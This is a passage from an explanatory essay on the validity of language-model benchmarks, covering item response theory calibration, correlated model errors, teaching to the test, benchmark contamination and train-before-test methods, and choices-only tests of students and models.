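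With only ten items per test, plain accuracy on a random selection was off by an average of 20.0 places in the ranking. Estimating ability from random items cut the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively cut it to 10.1. With 500 items the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the method helps most when tests must be short. It also avoids faulty questions, because an item with a wrong answer key is poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

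Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, studied more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, about 41 of the 5,600 items were enough to estimate a model's ability to within 0.157 on average, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. Two models that both scored 83.3 per cent on another benchmark had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder items. Rankings by ability also agreed better across related tests than rankings by raw accuracy. Between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, the correlation was 0.74 for ability and 0.50 for accuracy. Some of that agreement may still reflect model size, which Kearns found accounts for part of the correlation between tasks.

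Calibration can be useful even to someone who doubts that the scale measures an ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the answer key. Of the 200 items their method ranked as most suspicious, 95 per cent were mislabelled, according to reference labels from a panel of strong models.

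These results only partly answer the objection. They give a scale for comparing models with one another, but a model with an ability of 1.2 on that scale is not necessarily equal to a student with an ability of 1.2 on a human scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) therefore defines ability as performance within one benchmark and one testing procedure. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards and found systematic shifts in ability between the two procedures.

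### The problem of finding a population

Test makers need a representative sample of the population to calibrate a test, but nobody has settled what the population of language models is. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are adaptations of a few originals. Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add independent respondents.

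Related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. A tempting distractor attracts unrelated students too, so this alone does not prove a common origin. But in a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these links.

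Models from rival companies can also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A standard formula shows what such dependence costs. If n measurements all correlate with one another at r, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

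n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the results of 100 models on an item correlate at 0.2 for reasons other than their ability, they give about as much information about the item's difficulty as 4.8 independent models would. The results of 1,000 such models give as much as 5.0 would. A leaderboard with thousands of entries may therefore give a much less precise estimate of an item's difficulty than its size suggests.

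Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing models carefully. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more, although the closest pair still correlated at 0.78. Even one unusual model can distort an analysis. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

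Sühr and colleagues add that invariance may also fail between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model that gains ten percentage points in law after training on legal texts answers about 176 more questions correctly, while the same gain in chemistry adds about 30. A higher average could therefore reflect more general ability in one model and extra legal training in another.

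### Models beyond the calibrated range

New models pose a further problem because they are often stronger than any in the calibration sample. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the items none of their 102 models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test sends a much stronger model straight to these items but cannot rank them by difficulty. If the new model is far above even the hardest items, its answers provide little information about its ability. Under the information formula with a = 1, an item four units below a model's ability provides about one-fourteenth as much information as an item at its level.

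Li and colleagues tested how well a calibration holds for models left out of it. They calibrated a science benchmark without any of the 321 models from the Mixtral family, and the average error in estimating those models' abilities was 0.091, against 0.084 for a random selection of models. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error rose to 0.126. These results are encouraging but limited, because the error measures how closely ability estimates from a short test match those from the full test, and both use the same item parameters. If the parameters were wrong for the newer models, the two estimates could agree and both be wrong. A more independent check, predicting the later models' raw accuracy, gave an average error of 4.4 percentage points, up from 3.2.

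### What would settle the dispute

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models and drive progress. The remaining dispute is mainly about comparisons with people and claims to measure general traits. Researchers could test the comparisons directly by giving the same items to a large sample of people and to models from as many separate families as possible.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages and asked which items became harder or easier in translation, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. For each language, they used the most stable quarter of the items as anchors to align its difficulty scale with the English one, then tested every other item for a shift. They traced the instability to particular items rather than to the language as a whole.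 The same procedure would work for comparing people with models. If only a few items shifted, researchers could drop them and compare scores on the rest. If half did, or if the result changed whenever they left out one model family, a common scale would be hard to defend.

Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* cites a dispute over a widely used index of human values that fails the requirement across countries. The index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the requirement. A failure between people and models would therefore not by itself show that their scores can't be compared, and a success would cover only the items on the test. It is more useful to know whether equal scores predict equal performance elsewhere. Suppose a model and a group of trainee doctors had the same examination score. If they made equally many errors on real cases, the comparison would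 hold for that purpose, even if some items differed in relative difficulty between them. It would fail if the model made far more errors, even if the item difficulties matched.

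## The view that preparing for a test can be real learning

How a test-taker prepared also affects what the score predicts. Some educators have argued that teachers should teach to a test if it contains what pupils ought to learn, whereas the two views so far treat preparation mainly as a threat to the score's meaning.

### Tests worth teaching to

American educators in the 1980s called this measurement-driven instruction. According to *Should Instruction Be Measurement Driven?*, a conference paper that debates the idea, it occurs when a test has serious enough consequences for teachers or students to determine what teachers teach. Its best-known advocate was W. James Popham, an education professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote about it with four colleagues in *Measurement-Driven Instruction* (Popham, Cruse and colleagues, 1985). Popham thought a test's power over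 teaching was useful as long as its makers chose a manageable number of worthwhile skills and described each one clearly enough for teachers to plan lessons around it.

The argument holds only if preparation covers more than the tested items, as an example in *Teaching to the Test*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, shows. A district wants pupils to know 500 words and tests them on 25. A pupil who gets 60 per cent right probably knows about 300 of the 500. If her teacher drills the ten tested words she missed, her score rises to 100 per cent, but she knows only about 310 words, or 62 per cent of the list. If the teacher instead works through the whole list and she learns 100 more words, her expected score rises to 80 per cent, which matches the share of the list she now knows. Both approaches are teaching to the test, but only the second makes the score a good guide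 to what the pupil knows.

In a 1991 article, Popham proposed the standard that test preparation should not raise scores unless it also raises mastery of the whole domain being tested. Practising only in the test's own question format fails this standard, because pupils may be unable to use the skill in any other form.

A vocabulary list is an easy case because a district can print all 500 words, but nobody can list everything that reading comprehension involves. For such skills, John Frederiksen and Allan Collins argued in 1989 that schools adapt to whatever tests they face, so a test maker should judge a test partly by the teaching it produces. They called a test "systemically valid" if it leads schools to develop the skills it is meant to measure. They favoured direct tests, such as having students write an essay to show that they can write, with marking criteria that students could learn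 to apply to their own work. Practising for such a test means practising the skill, but these tests give up the speed and coverage of multiple-choice papers.

### The effect of a test on teaching

Washback, or backwash, is the effect a test has on the teaching and learning that come before it. The effect is good when an oral exam leads a language class to practise speaking, but a grammar exam has bad washback if it leads the class to give up speaking practice.

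*The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* (Phelps, 2010) collects studies that found good washback from exams that students must pass to leave school. The economist John Bishop compared places with and without such exams, using international tests with no consequences for students or schools. Students in places with a leaving exam did better, even several years before they took it, and the advantage was larger at 13 than at 9. Linda Winfield of the Educational Testing Service found a similar pattern in American reading scores. Schools with minimum-competency tests had no advantage in the fourth grade, but in the eighth grade their white students scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than white students in other schools. For black students, the difference was 0.38.

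Schools could hardly have drilled pupils for the tests in these studies, so the gains probably reflect learning. It is less certain that the exams caused them, because places that adopt a leaving exam may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The age pattern is also inconsistent. Norman Frederiksen found that pupils in American states with high-stakes tests gained the most at age 9 (7.9 points on a 500-point scale) and only 0.6 points at 17. Phelps argues that the older students had already absorbed the earlier gains.

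### The Lake Wobegon dispute

In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, reported that elementary pupils in every US state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Commentators named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. Every state could be above average because the publishers had calculated the average from a sample of pupils tested in an earlier year. South Carolina, for example, compared its 1989 pupils with a sample from 1981. Pupils in every state could therefore have beaten the average by learning more than the earlier sample had.

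Cannell accepted that old norms played a part, but he mainly blamed cheating and lax security. South Carolina's teachers could look at the booklets for this test before test day, and the state did not change the questions every year. The state guarded its graduation exam much more carefully, with sealed booklets and outside supervisors.

Researchers at CRESST, a federally funded testing centre, put more blame on pressure and the preparation it encouraged. Lorrie Shepard counted 40 states where test results had serious consequences for pupils or where the media used them to rank schools and districts. She reported that 67 per cent of kindergarten teachers were using methods they considered bad for young children because of demands from parents and accountability systems. Her colleagues cited an early audit in one district, where pupils did worse on a test the district had stopped using. The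 survey evidence shows that pressure was widespread and changed teaching, but it doesn't measure how many points pressure added to any state's scores.

Phelps, who sides with Cannell, tried to measure this. He took each state's lead over the national midpoint, in percentage points, and subtracted the lead expected from its results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. He treated the remainder as score inflation.

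| State's practice | Average inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| Had a high-stakes test | 11.4 |
| Had no high-stakes test | 8.2 |
| Changed questions between years | 9.3 |
| Reused questions | 10.0 |
| Tight security | 8.9 |
| Moderate security | 9.7 |
| Lax security | 10.6 |

These differences are small, and each row covers at most 13 states. When Phelps put all the factors into one regression on the 20 states with complete data, high stakes were associated with 6.5 points less inflation, although the result was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.085). The strongest predictor was a low NAEP score, which Phelps interprets as a sign that weak states inflated their results to compensate. Part of that relationship is arithmetic. He calculated inflation by subtracting the NAEP lead, so any error in a state's NAEP figure moves its NAEP score and its calculated inflation in opposite directions.

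The regression doesn't support Cannell's explanation either, since neither security (p = 0.61) nor changing the questions (p = 0.85) had a detectable effect. Phelps acknowledges that this is a poor test, because states could describe the security of a different test from the one with the inflated scores.

Some of the dispute is about what "high-stakes" means. Shepard counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers ranked districts by it. Phelps requires consequences set out in law, and by his definition all but one of Cannell's tests had low stakes. Both sides agree that administrators wanted good headlines. Their explanations are also compatible, since a teacher can drill the exact questions only if test security is loose enough for her to see them. This doesn't count against Popham's position, because drilling those questions is what the first vocabulary teacher did.

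### How much coaching adds

Phelps also argues that if preparation greatly inflated scores, experiments on coaching should show large effects. The best-known evidence is on commercial SAT courses. In a 1990 meta-analysis of 21 published comparison studies, Betsy Becker found that coaching raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. That is about 9 and 16 points on sections scored from 200 to 800, and would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th in verbal and the 56th in mathematics.

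These studies need a comparison group because students tend to improve just by retaking the SAT. The testing researcher Donald Powers noticed that more rigorous studies found smaller effects, and that doubling the hours of coaching did not double the gain. Practice on sample questions helped most. According to Phelps, the best-controlled experiments suggest that coached students benefit mainly from knowing the format, which lets them work faster and reach more questions. This kind of test-wiseness is harmless, and students can get it from a free practice paper.

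These results suggest that a short course has a limited effect on scores when the test is secure and its questions are new. They provide little evidence about the effect of a year of lessons aimed at a test whose questions the teacher has already seen, as happened in many of Cannell's states.

### Training on the test task

AI developers can prepare models for tests on a much larger scale than any coaching company can prepare students. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish two kinds of preparation, similar to those in the vocabulary example.

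Training on test items is contamination. For instance, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes prompting the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a music task. The model's output included four vocal ranges that appear in the task's hidden test but not in the instructions.

Training on the test task uses knowledge of the kind of questions in a benchmark, without needing the questions themselves. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some training text to resemble question answering, and the makers of Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by its effect on benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an open version of the practice, in which a program scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and developers keep the top 10 per cent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training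 on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

Close copies of test items fall between the two. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes how to tell what a model learns from them. The researchers train a model on reworded versions of half a benchmark, then test it on both halves and on a related benchmark. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the related benchmark, the model has learned something that helps with that benchmark's questions but not with the wider skill.

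### Giving every model the same preparation

If nobody can stop this preparation, an evaluator can give it to everyone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are models that have had only their initial training on text. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report practices of this kind, and compared the groups with this equation:

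A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy and C is the amount of computation used in training. Accuracy stays at the guessing level, r, until log C passes a threshold, c, and then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. ε is random noise.

The newer models led the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the differences on both tests were small and statistically insignificant, with the newer models half a point behind on MMLU.

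Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had prepared more. In the first, fine-tuning copies of the larger older models gave the copies a similar lead over the originals, and fine-tuning both groups removed it. In the second, the researchers changed the question format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the program scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text, but they had a large lead when the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU. Removing the lettered options from MMLU made the lead there disappear. Memorised questions are therefore an unlikely cause. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

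By Popham's standard, the preparation behind the MMLU gain was poor, because it raised scores without a matching rise in knowledge. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model that trains on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by learning a real skill that the newer ones already had. Equal scores after equal training therefore do not prove that the newer models' original lead reflected no real difference in skill.

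There is also evidence that developers do not tune their models for particular benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and from benchmarks they had not. The two estimates differed by little more than estimates from a random split of the benchmarks did. But training on a common format such as multiple choice would raise scores on both sets, so this comparison could easily miss such training.

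### Later tests of the method

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal preparation. This means that two benchmarks put roughly 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order before the preparation and 88 per cent after it.

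This agreement partly reflects the size of the models. After preparation, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 70 per cent before, and that factor rose with the computation used in training. As with Kearns's correlations, the agreement does not prove that the benchmarks measure a particular ability. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than 20 per cent of the models, which may make the method look more reliable than it is.

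Wang and Heckel (2026), a separate team, criticised the method's dependence on training data in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. When they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics collections, its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the collection.

Their alternative needs only one solved problem. The model first practises on that problem to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark's questions repeatedly and is rewarded whenever it gives its own most common answer, so it never sees the answer key. The choice of solved problem changed MATH500 accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Models did almost as well on a half of the benchmark that they had not practised on, which suggests that practising on the test questions was not simply cheating.

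Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other developers had trained further to improve its reasoning. These led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after equal preparation. One solved problem can't teach much mathematics, so this suggests more strongly than the GSM8K result that the base model already had the ability. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, so the finding does not apply to all further training.

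Research on what happens inside a model also supports this view. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, studied 18 models on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and split the effect of fine-tuning into a part that is the same for every question and a part that varies. The constant part alone kept 85 per cent of the improvement, although it cannot store answers to individual questions. When they trained only a constant adjustment from scratch, average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

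One study concludes that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. A constant adjustment is sufficient for the improvement but not always necessary, since the varying part could produce much of it alone: 61 per cent, and more under two other ways of removing the constant part. The constant adjustment worked less well when models had to learn something new, keeping 74 per cent of the gain for arbitrary rules such as a letter cipher.

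If they are right, much of this preparation is more like a practice paper that calms a nervous student than a course in the subject.

### Fair rankings and uncertain levels

Equal preparation is most useful for ranking models. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent and model B scores 75, but both score 80 after the same fine-tuning. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work then has no reason to prefer B. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, equal preparation shifted models by an average of 7.7 places in a GSM8K ranking of 56, and one model by 21, so it can change which model a company chooses.

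Rankings can still be unfair afterwards. If B has memorised some of the benchmark's answers, fine-tuning A on similar questions does not give A those answers. The method also assumes that training on a task eventually stops helping, and that every model gets enough training to reach that point. Otherwise a model that prepared more beforehand will still be ahead.

The method also requires a lot of computing and often cannot be used. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on advanced chips, compared with about 400 for running the tests. Many benchmarks have no training questions, and Zhang and colleagues note that some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their commercial models.

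If every student in a class takes the same coaching course, their ranking may be fair, but all their marks may overstate what they know. The 80 per cent that A and B both score could likewise include skill with lettered options. It also measures what they can do after training, which Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential. They recommend ordinary testing for anyone who wants to know how a model performs as it is.

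A model's scores before and after preparation can both matter. Wang and Heckel gave base models a benchmark of clinical cases, which required them to diagnose a patient from the history, examination and test results. The models did poorly at first, but after extra training they were comparable in accuracy to human doctors. A developer who saw only the first score would have underestimated what the models could become, but a hospital that installed one without the extra training should expect it to do as poorly as it did at first.

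## What it shows when an item is answered without the question or passage

Even when models have been prepared equally, a model's score can reflect skill at multiple-choice questions as well as knowledge of the subject. Researchers can study that skill by planting clues in questions to see who uses them, or by removing part of each question to see which ones people and models still get right.

### Tests with planted clues

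According to *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000), Gibb wrote the first comprehensive measure of test-wiseness in 1964. It had 70 history questions, ten for each of seven clues to the answer. In some questions, the right option was longer or more precise than the others, resembled a word in the question, or stood out by its grammar. In others, some options were absurd or contained words such as "always" and "never", or a different question gave the answer away. The 101 college students who had received training scored significantly higher than the 92 who had not.

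Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of Health Science Students*, wrote two 24-item forms with medical content, each with four items for each of six clues. The clues included options that mean much the same and an "umbrella" option that covers the others. On average, 39 new medical students got 64 per cent right on one form and 66 per cent on the other. Internal consistency was 0.65 for each form and 0.79 for the two together, much better than the 0.39 of the test that Tsuchihira used. At 0.65, a student's mark on one form would typically be about eight percentage points away from her true level, which is too imprecise for judging one student but good enough for comparing groups. Some of the marks may reflect medical knowledge, but nursing and medical students improved significantly after lessons in test-taking, which suggests that the forms measure test-wiseness.

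Yang looked for the same kinds of clue in the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Two judges marked the practice-test items that seemed open to test-wiseness, and Yang kept those that an analysis of 390 Chinese candidates' answers also flagged. Between 48 and 64 per cent of the listening and reading items met both conditions, and the candidates scored significantly higher on them than on the rest. This difference is hard to interpret because their answers had helped determine which items counted as susceptible.

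Yang then asked 40 of the candidates to think aloud while they worked. The 23 test-wise students did better on the susceptible items than the other 17, but they also knew more. Rogers and Bateson, whose model Yang used, had concluded that students need some knowledge of the subject to use such clues. For example, a student can't notice that two options mean the same thing unless she knows what they mean.

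Some clues are in the options alone. Yang reproduces an example from a researcher named Smith, who listed these four options without their question:

- before breakfast
- on a full stomach
- with meals
- before going to bed

Three of the options concern food and two concern the time of day. Only "before breakfast" belongs to both groups, and it is the right answer. A question writer can easily create this pattern by starting from the right answer and changing one feature at a time to make plausible wrong ones. When Smith gave adults only the options, they chose the right answers more often than chance would predict. Researchers now call this a partial-input test, because the test-taker sees only part of each item.

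### Reading questions without the passages

An examiner can give a reading test's questions without the passages. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments in which 197 college students answered questions this way and scored well above chance. Students with high verbal SAT scores tended to do better on this task too, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be the ones that ordinary candidates found hard. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the task depended substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages.

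A later experiment with the Nelson–Denny, a reading test for older students and adults, suggests how large such an effect can be. Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013), in *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, gave 115 undergraduates the questions without the passages. Each form has 38 questions with five options, so blind guessing would give about eight right answers. The students averaged between 16 and 17. They got about 55 per cent of the science questions right but about 30 per cent of the humanities questions, perhaps because general knowledge helps more with science. Students with high verbal comprehension scores (above 120, where 100 is average) got 18 or 19 questions right, compared with 13 or 14 for students who scored 100 or below.

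The SAT's publisher, the College Board, introduced a revised test in 1994. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* describes a repeat of the experiment with two forms of the new test. Students without the passages again did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their verbal scores. More than 60 per cent of the items were judged flawed.

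The word "flawed" implies a strict standard. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, explain the reasoning behind a similar figure that Katz and Lautenschlager published in 1995. If a question depends on the passage, students who haven't seen the passage should find the wrong options at least as attractive as the right one. By that standard, a five-option item that 35 per cent of students get right without the passage is flawed, even if 85 per cent get it right after reading. Some students can answer such an item correctly without the passage, but most of those who get it right would still need it.

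### How students managed it

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) of the Educational Testing Service gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, but without the passages. The students then completed a questionnaire about their strategies. They most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions, and working out the passage's main theme from all the questions and options together. These strategies were also more likely to produce right answers than the many others in the questionnaire.

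Suppose three questions about a missing passage mention a railway's broken promises, its angry passengers and its falling income. From these alone, a student can infer that the author is criticising the railway and reject an option that says the passage celebrates its success. Working out a theme from several pieces of text is also part of reading a passage. Powers (1995) later analysed the same data in *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, treating the exercise as a test of verbal reasoning, and found that male and female students approached it in much the same way.

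*Testing Column* (Viadero, 1994), an *Education Week* article, reports that the researchers compared 350 high school juniors, who answered without the passages, with 10,000 students who had taken the new test with its passages in an earlier trial. The juniors beat chance but did less well than the students with passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. The researchers had chosen strong students for the group without passages, so the gap might have been larger if the two groups had been equally able. Half of the juniors thought skipping the passages might be useful when time was short, but most still advised reading them.

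If students combine clues from several questions, they should do better when they can see more questions. Freedle and Kostin (1996) confirmed this in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*. When a passage had more questions, students who hadn't seen it guessed a higher percentage of them correctly, and the correlation between a question's results with and without the passage was also higher. Freedle and Kostin attribute the higher correlation to students looking for a coherent theme in both cases, and conclude that the SAT reading test is probably valid. Their explanation could also account for Katz and colleagues' finding that much the same questions were hard with and without the passages. But students can still gain marks by combining clues in the questions, which a test of reading passages is not meant to reward.

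Students taking the current SAT can no longer combine clues from several questions about the same passage. Until the test went digital, it had nine reading passages of 400 to 750 words with several questions each. Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, report that it now has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words with one question each. The College Board made the change to suit adaptive testing on computers. Among nearly 90,000 students who took both versions, reading and writing scores correlated at 0.87, almost as closely as the scores of students who took the paper version twice (0.89). Combining clues therefore probably had little effect by itself on how students ranked when they had the passages. Nobody in the study answered without the passages, so it doesn't show whether students could still guess the answers to single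 questions.

### Whether passages or questions make an item hard

The two sides also argued about what makes a reading item difficult. Freedle and Kostin replied to Katz and colleagues in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They reasoned that if students use the passages, features of the passages should help predict how many students get each item right. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a response from Katz's side, they used 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. The passage features accounted for much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while the question features accounted for little. Freedle and Kostin later applied a similar method to 337 TOEFL listening items and reported in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* that features of the talks and their relation to the questions explained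 at least a third of the variation in difficulty.

The result depends partly on how the features were classified. Some described an overlap between passage and item, such as the number of words an option shares with the passage, and Sorrells and Britton note that only one of the eight significant predictors described the item alone. Using passage features as evidence of reading is also a problem, because a passage about an abstract subject is likely to have questions in abstract language, which a student who saw only the questions might find hard too.

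Katz and Lautenschlager (2001), in *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*, tried to avoid this problem by separating the two influences experimentally. They found that factors unrelated to the passage explained up to three-quarters of the systematic variation in difficulty and more than half of the total variation.

Their result doesn't show how much reading the passage raises scores, because the passage can raise scores on every item without explaining any of the variation in difficulty between items. Suppose 40, 50 and 60 per cent of students answer three items correctly without the passage, and 60, 70 and 80 per cent do so with it. Reading adds 20 percentage points to each item, but the results without the passage perfectly predict the differences in difficulty with it, so the passage explains none of that variation.

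Freedle and Kostin had suggested checking more directly whether high scorers came away with a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton tried something close to this with 347 US Air Force recruits, who read 16 passages and answered multiple-choice questions about them. The recruits also took a test that compared how they related the ideas in each passage with how two experts related them. The two tests appeared to measure very similar things, which supports Freedle and Kostin, although general knowledge could have raised scores on both. The test of related ideas predicted the recruits' final grades at technical school better than the multiple-choice questions did.

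The SAT studies show that candidates could answer many questions without the passages, but not that candidates who had the passages ignored them. Critics of AI benchmarks can make the same unsupported inference when they assume that a model able to answer without the question ignores the question when given it.

### From missing premises to missing questions

AI researchers began using partial-input tests on language systems in the late 2010s. They tested early on natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 researchers trained "hypothesis-only" systems that never saw the premise. Such a system can learn, for example, to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word "not" if the dataset's writers tend to produce contradictions by adding that word.

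"Choices-only" tests soon followed, in which the system, like Smith's adults, is given the options of a multiple-choice question but not the question itself. Early systems were too simple to infer the missing question, so researchers usually attributed their success to superficial patterns in the data. That explanation became less certain once models could reason at length before answering.

### Twelve models without the questions

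Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They drew 1,000 random items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). The models answered each item both with the question and with only the options. In each condition, they answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, and the instructions allowed "any strategy necessary".

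Every model scored well above chance with the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, where blind guessing would give about 25. Reasoning helped less often when the question was missing. With only the options, it improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question, it did so in 25 according to the paper's results section, or 27 according to its introduction. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

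The gains from reasoning also varied between models. Given only the ARC answer options, GPT-5 Mini improved from 46.4 to 52.9 per cent with reasoning, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 43.3 to 44.4 per cent. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its accuracy only slightly.

These scores depend somewhat on the instructions. When Balepur and colleagues used a standard prompt instead of their own, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on ARC after reasoning fell from 53.5 to 49.1 per cent. The models lost marks mostly because they declined to answer. Adding "I don't know" as an option also lowered some scores by a few points, but they remained far above chance.

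On ARC and MMLU, models did much better with the question than without it, so they cannot have been relying on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command-R did about as well without the questions as with them when they answered directly, so their ordinary scores were poor evidence that they could answer graduate-level questions. Having the question made a clearly larger difference when the same models reasoned first.

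### What 55.7 per cent means

Test makers often correct a score for guessing. Suppose a test-taker can work out a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Her score is k plus a quarter of what remains:

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.557

k = (0.557 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.41

GPT-5 would then have worked out about 41 per cent of the ARC answers from the options alone and guessed the other 59 per cent. With 1,000 items, the 41 per cent figure has a margin of random error of about 4 percentage points either way.

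The formula assumes that every item has four options and that the model either works out the answer or picks one of the four at random. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model can often rule out some options without being sure of the answer. If GPT-5 could rule out two wrong options on every item, it would score 50 per cent by guessing between the other two, and it would need to work out the answer on only about 11 per cent of items to reach 55.7 per cent. If instead tempting wrong options made it do worse than chance on the items it couldn't work out, the share it did work out would be higher than 41 per cent.

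The figures of 11 and 41 per cent both estimate how often the options alone were enough for a model to answer an ARC item. A model may do this by a trick or by knowing the science, so neither figure measures how many items are faulty.

### How the models chose

To find out which, Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that three of the models wrote when given only the answer options. One researcher sorted 180 ARC responses, some right and some wrong, by the strategies they contained. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them and agreed 93 per cent of the time.

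| Strategy | Example from the models' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Choosing "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Eliminating a false option | Rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Seeing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guessing that it asks how to get reliable results |
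| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

The researchers consider only the shallow cues clearly problematic. They think the other strategies use skills that the items were meant to test, or go beyond those skills. On ARC, responses that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of being right, after controlling for the model and the other strategies. On MMLU, no strategy made a significant difference.

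A model's written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer, although the reasoning passed several checks. In one check, the researchers changed the options in 42 items, for instance by duplicating the right answer or making it false. The models always mentioned the change or switched to another answer.

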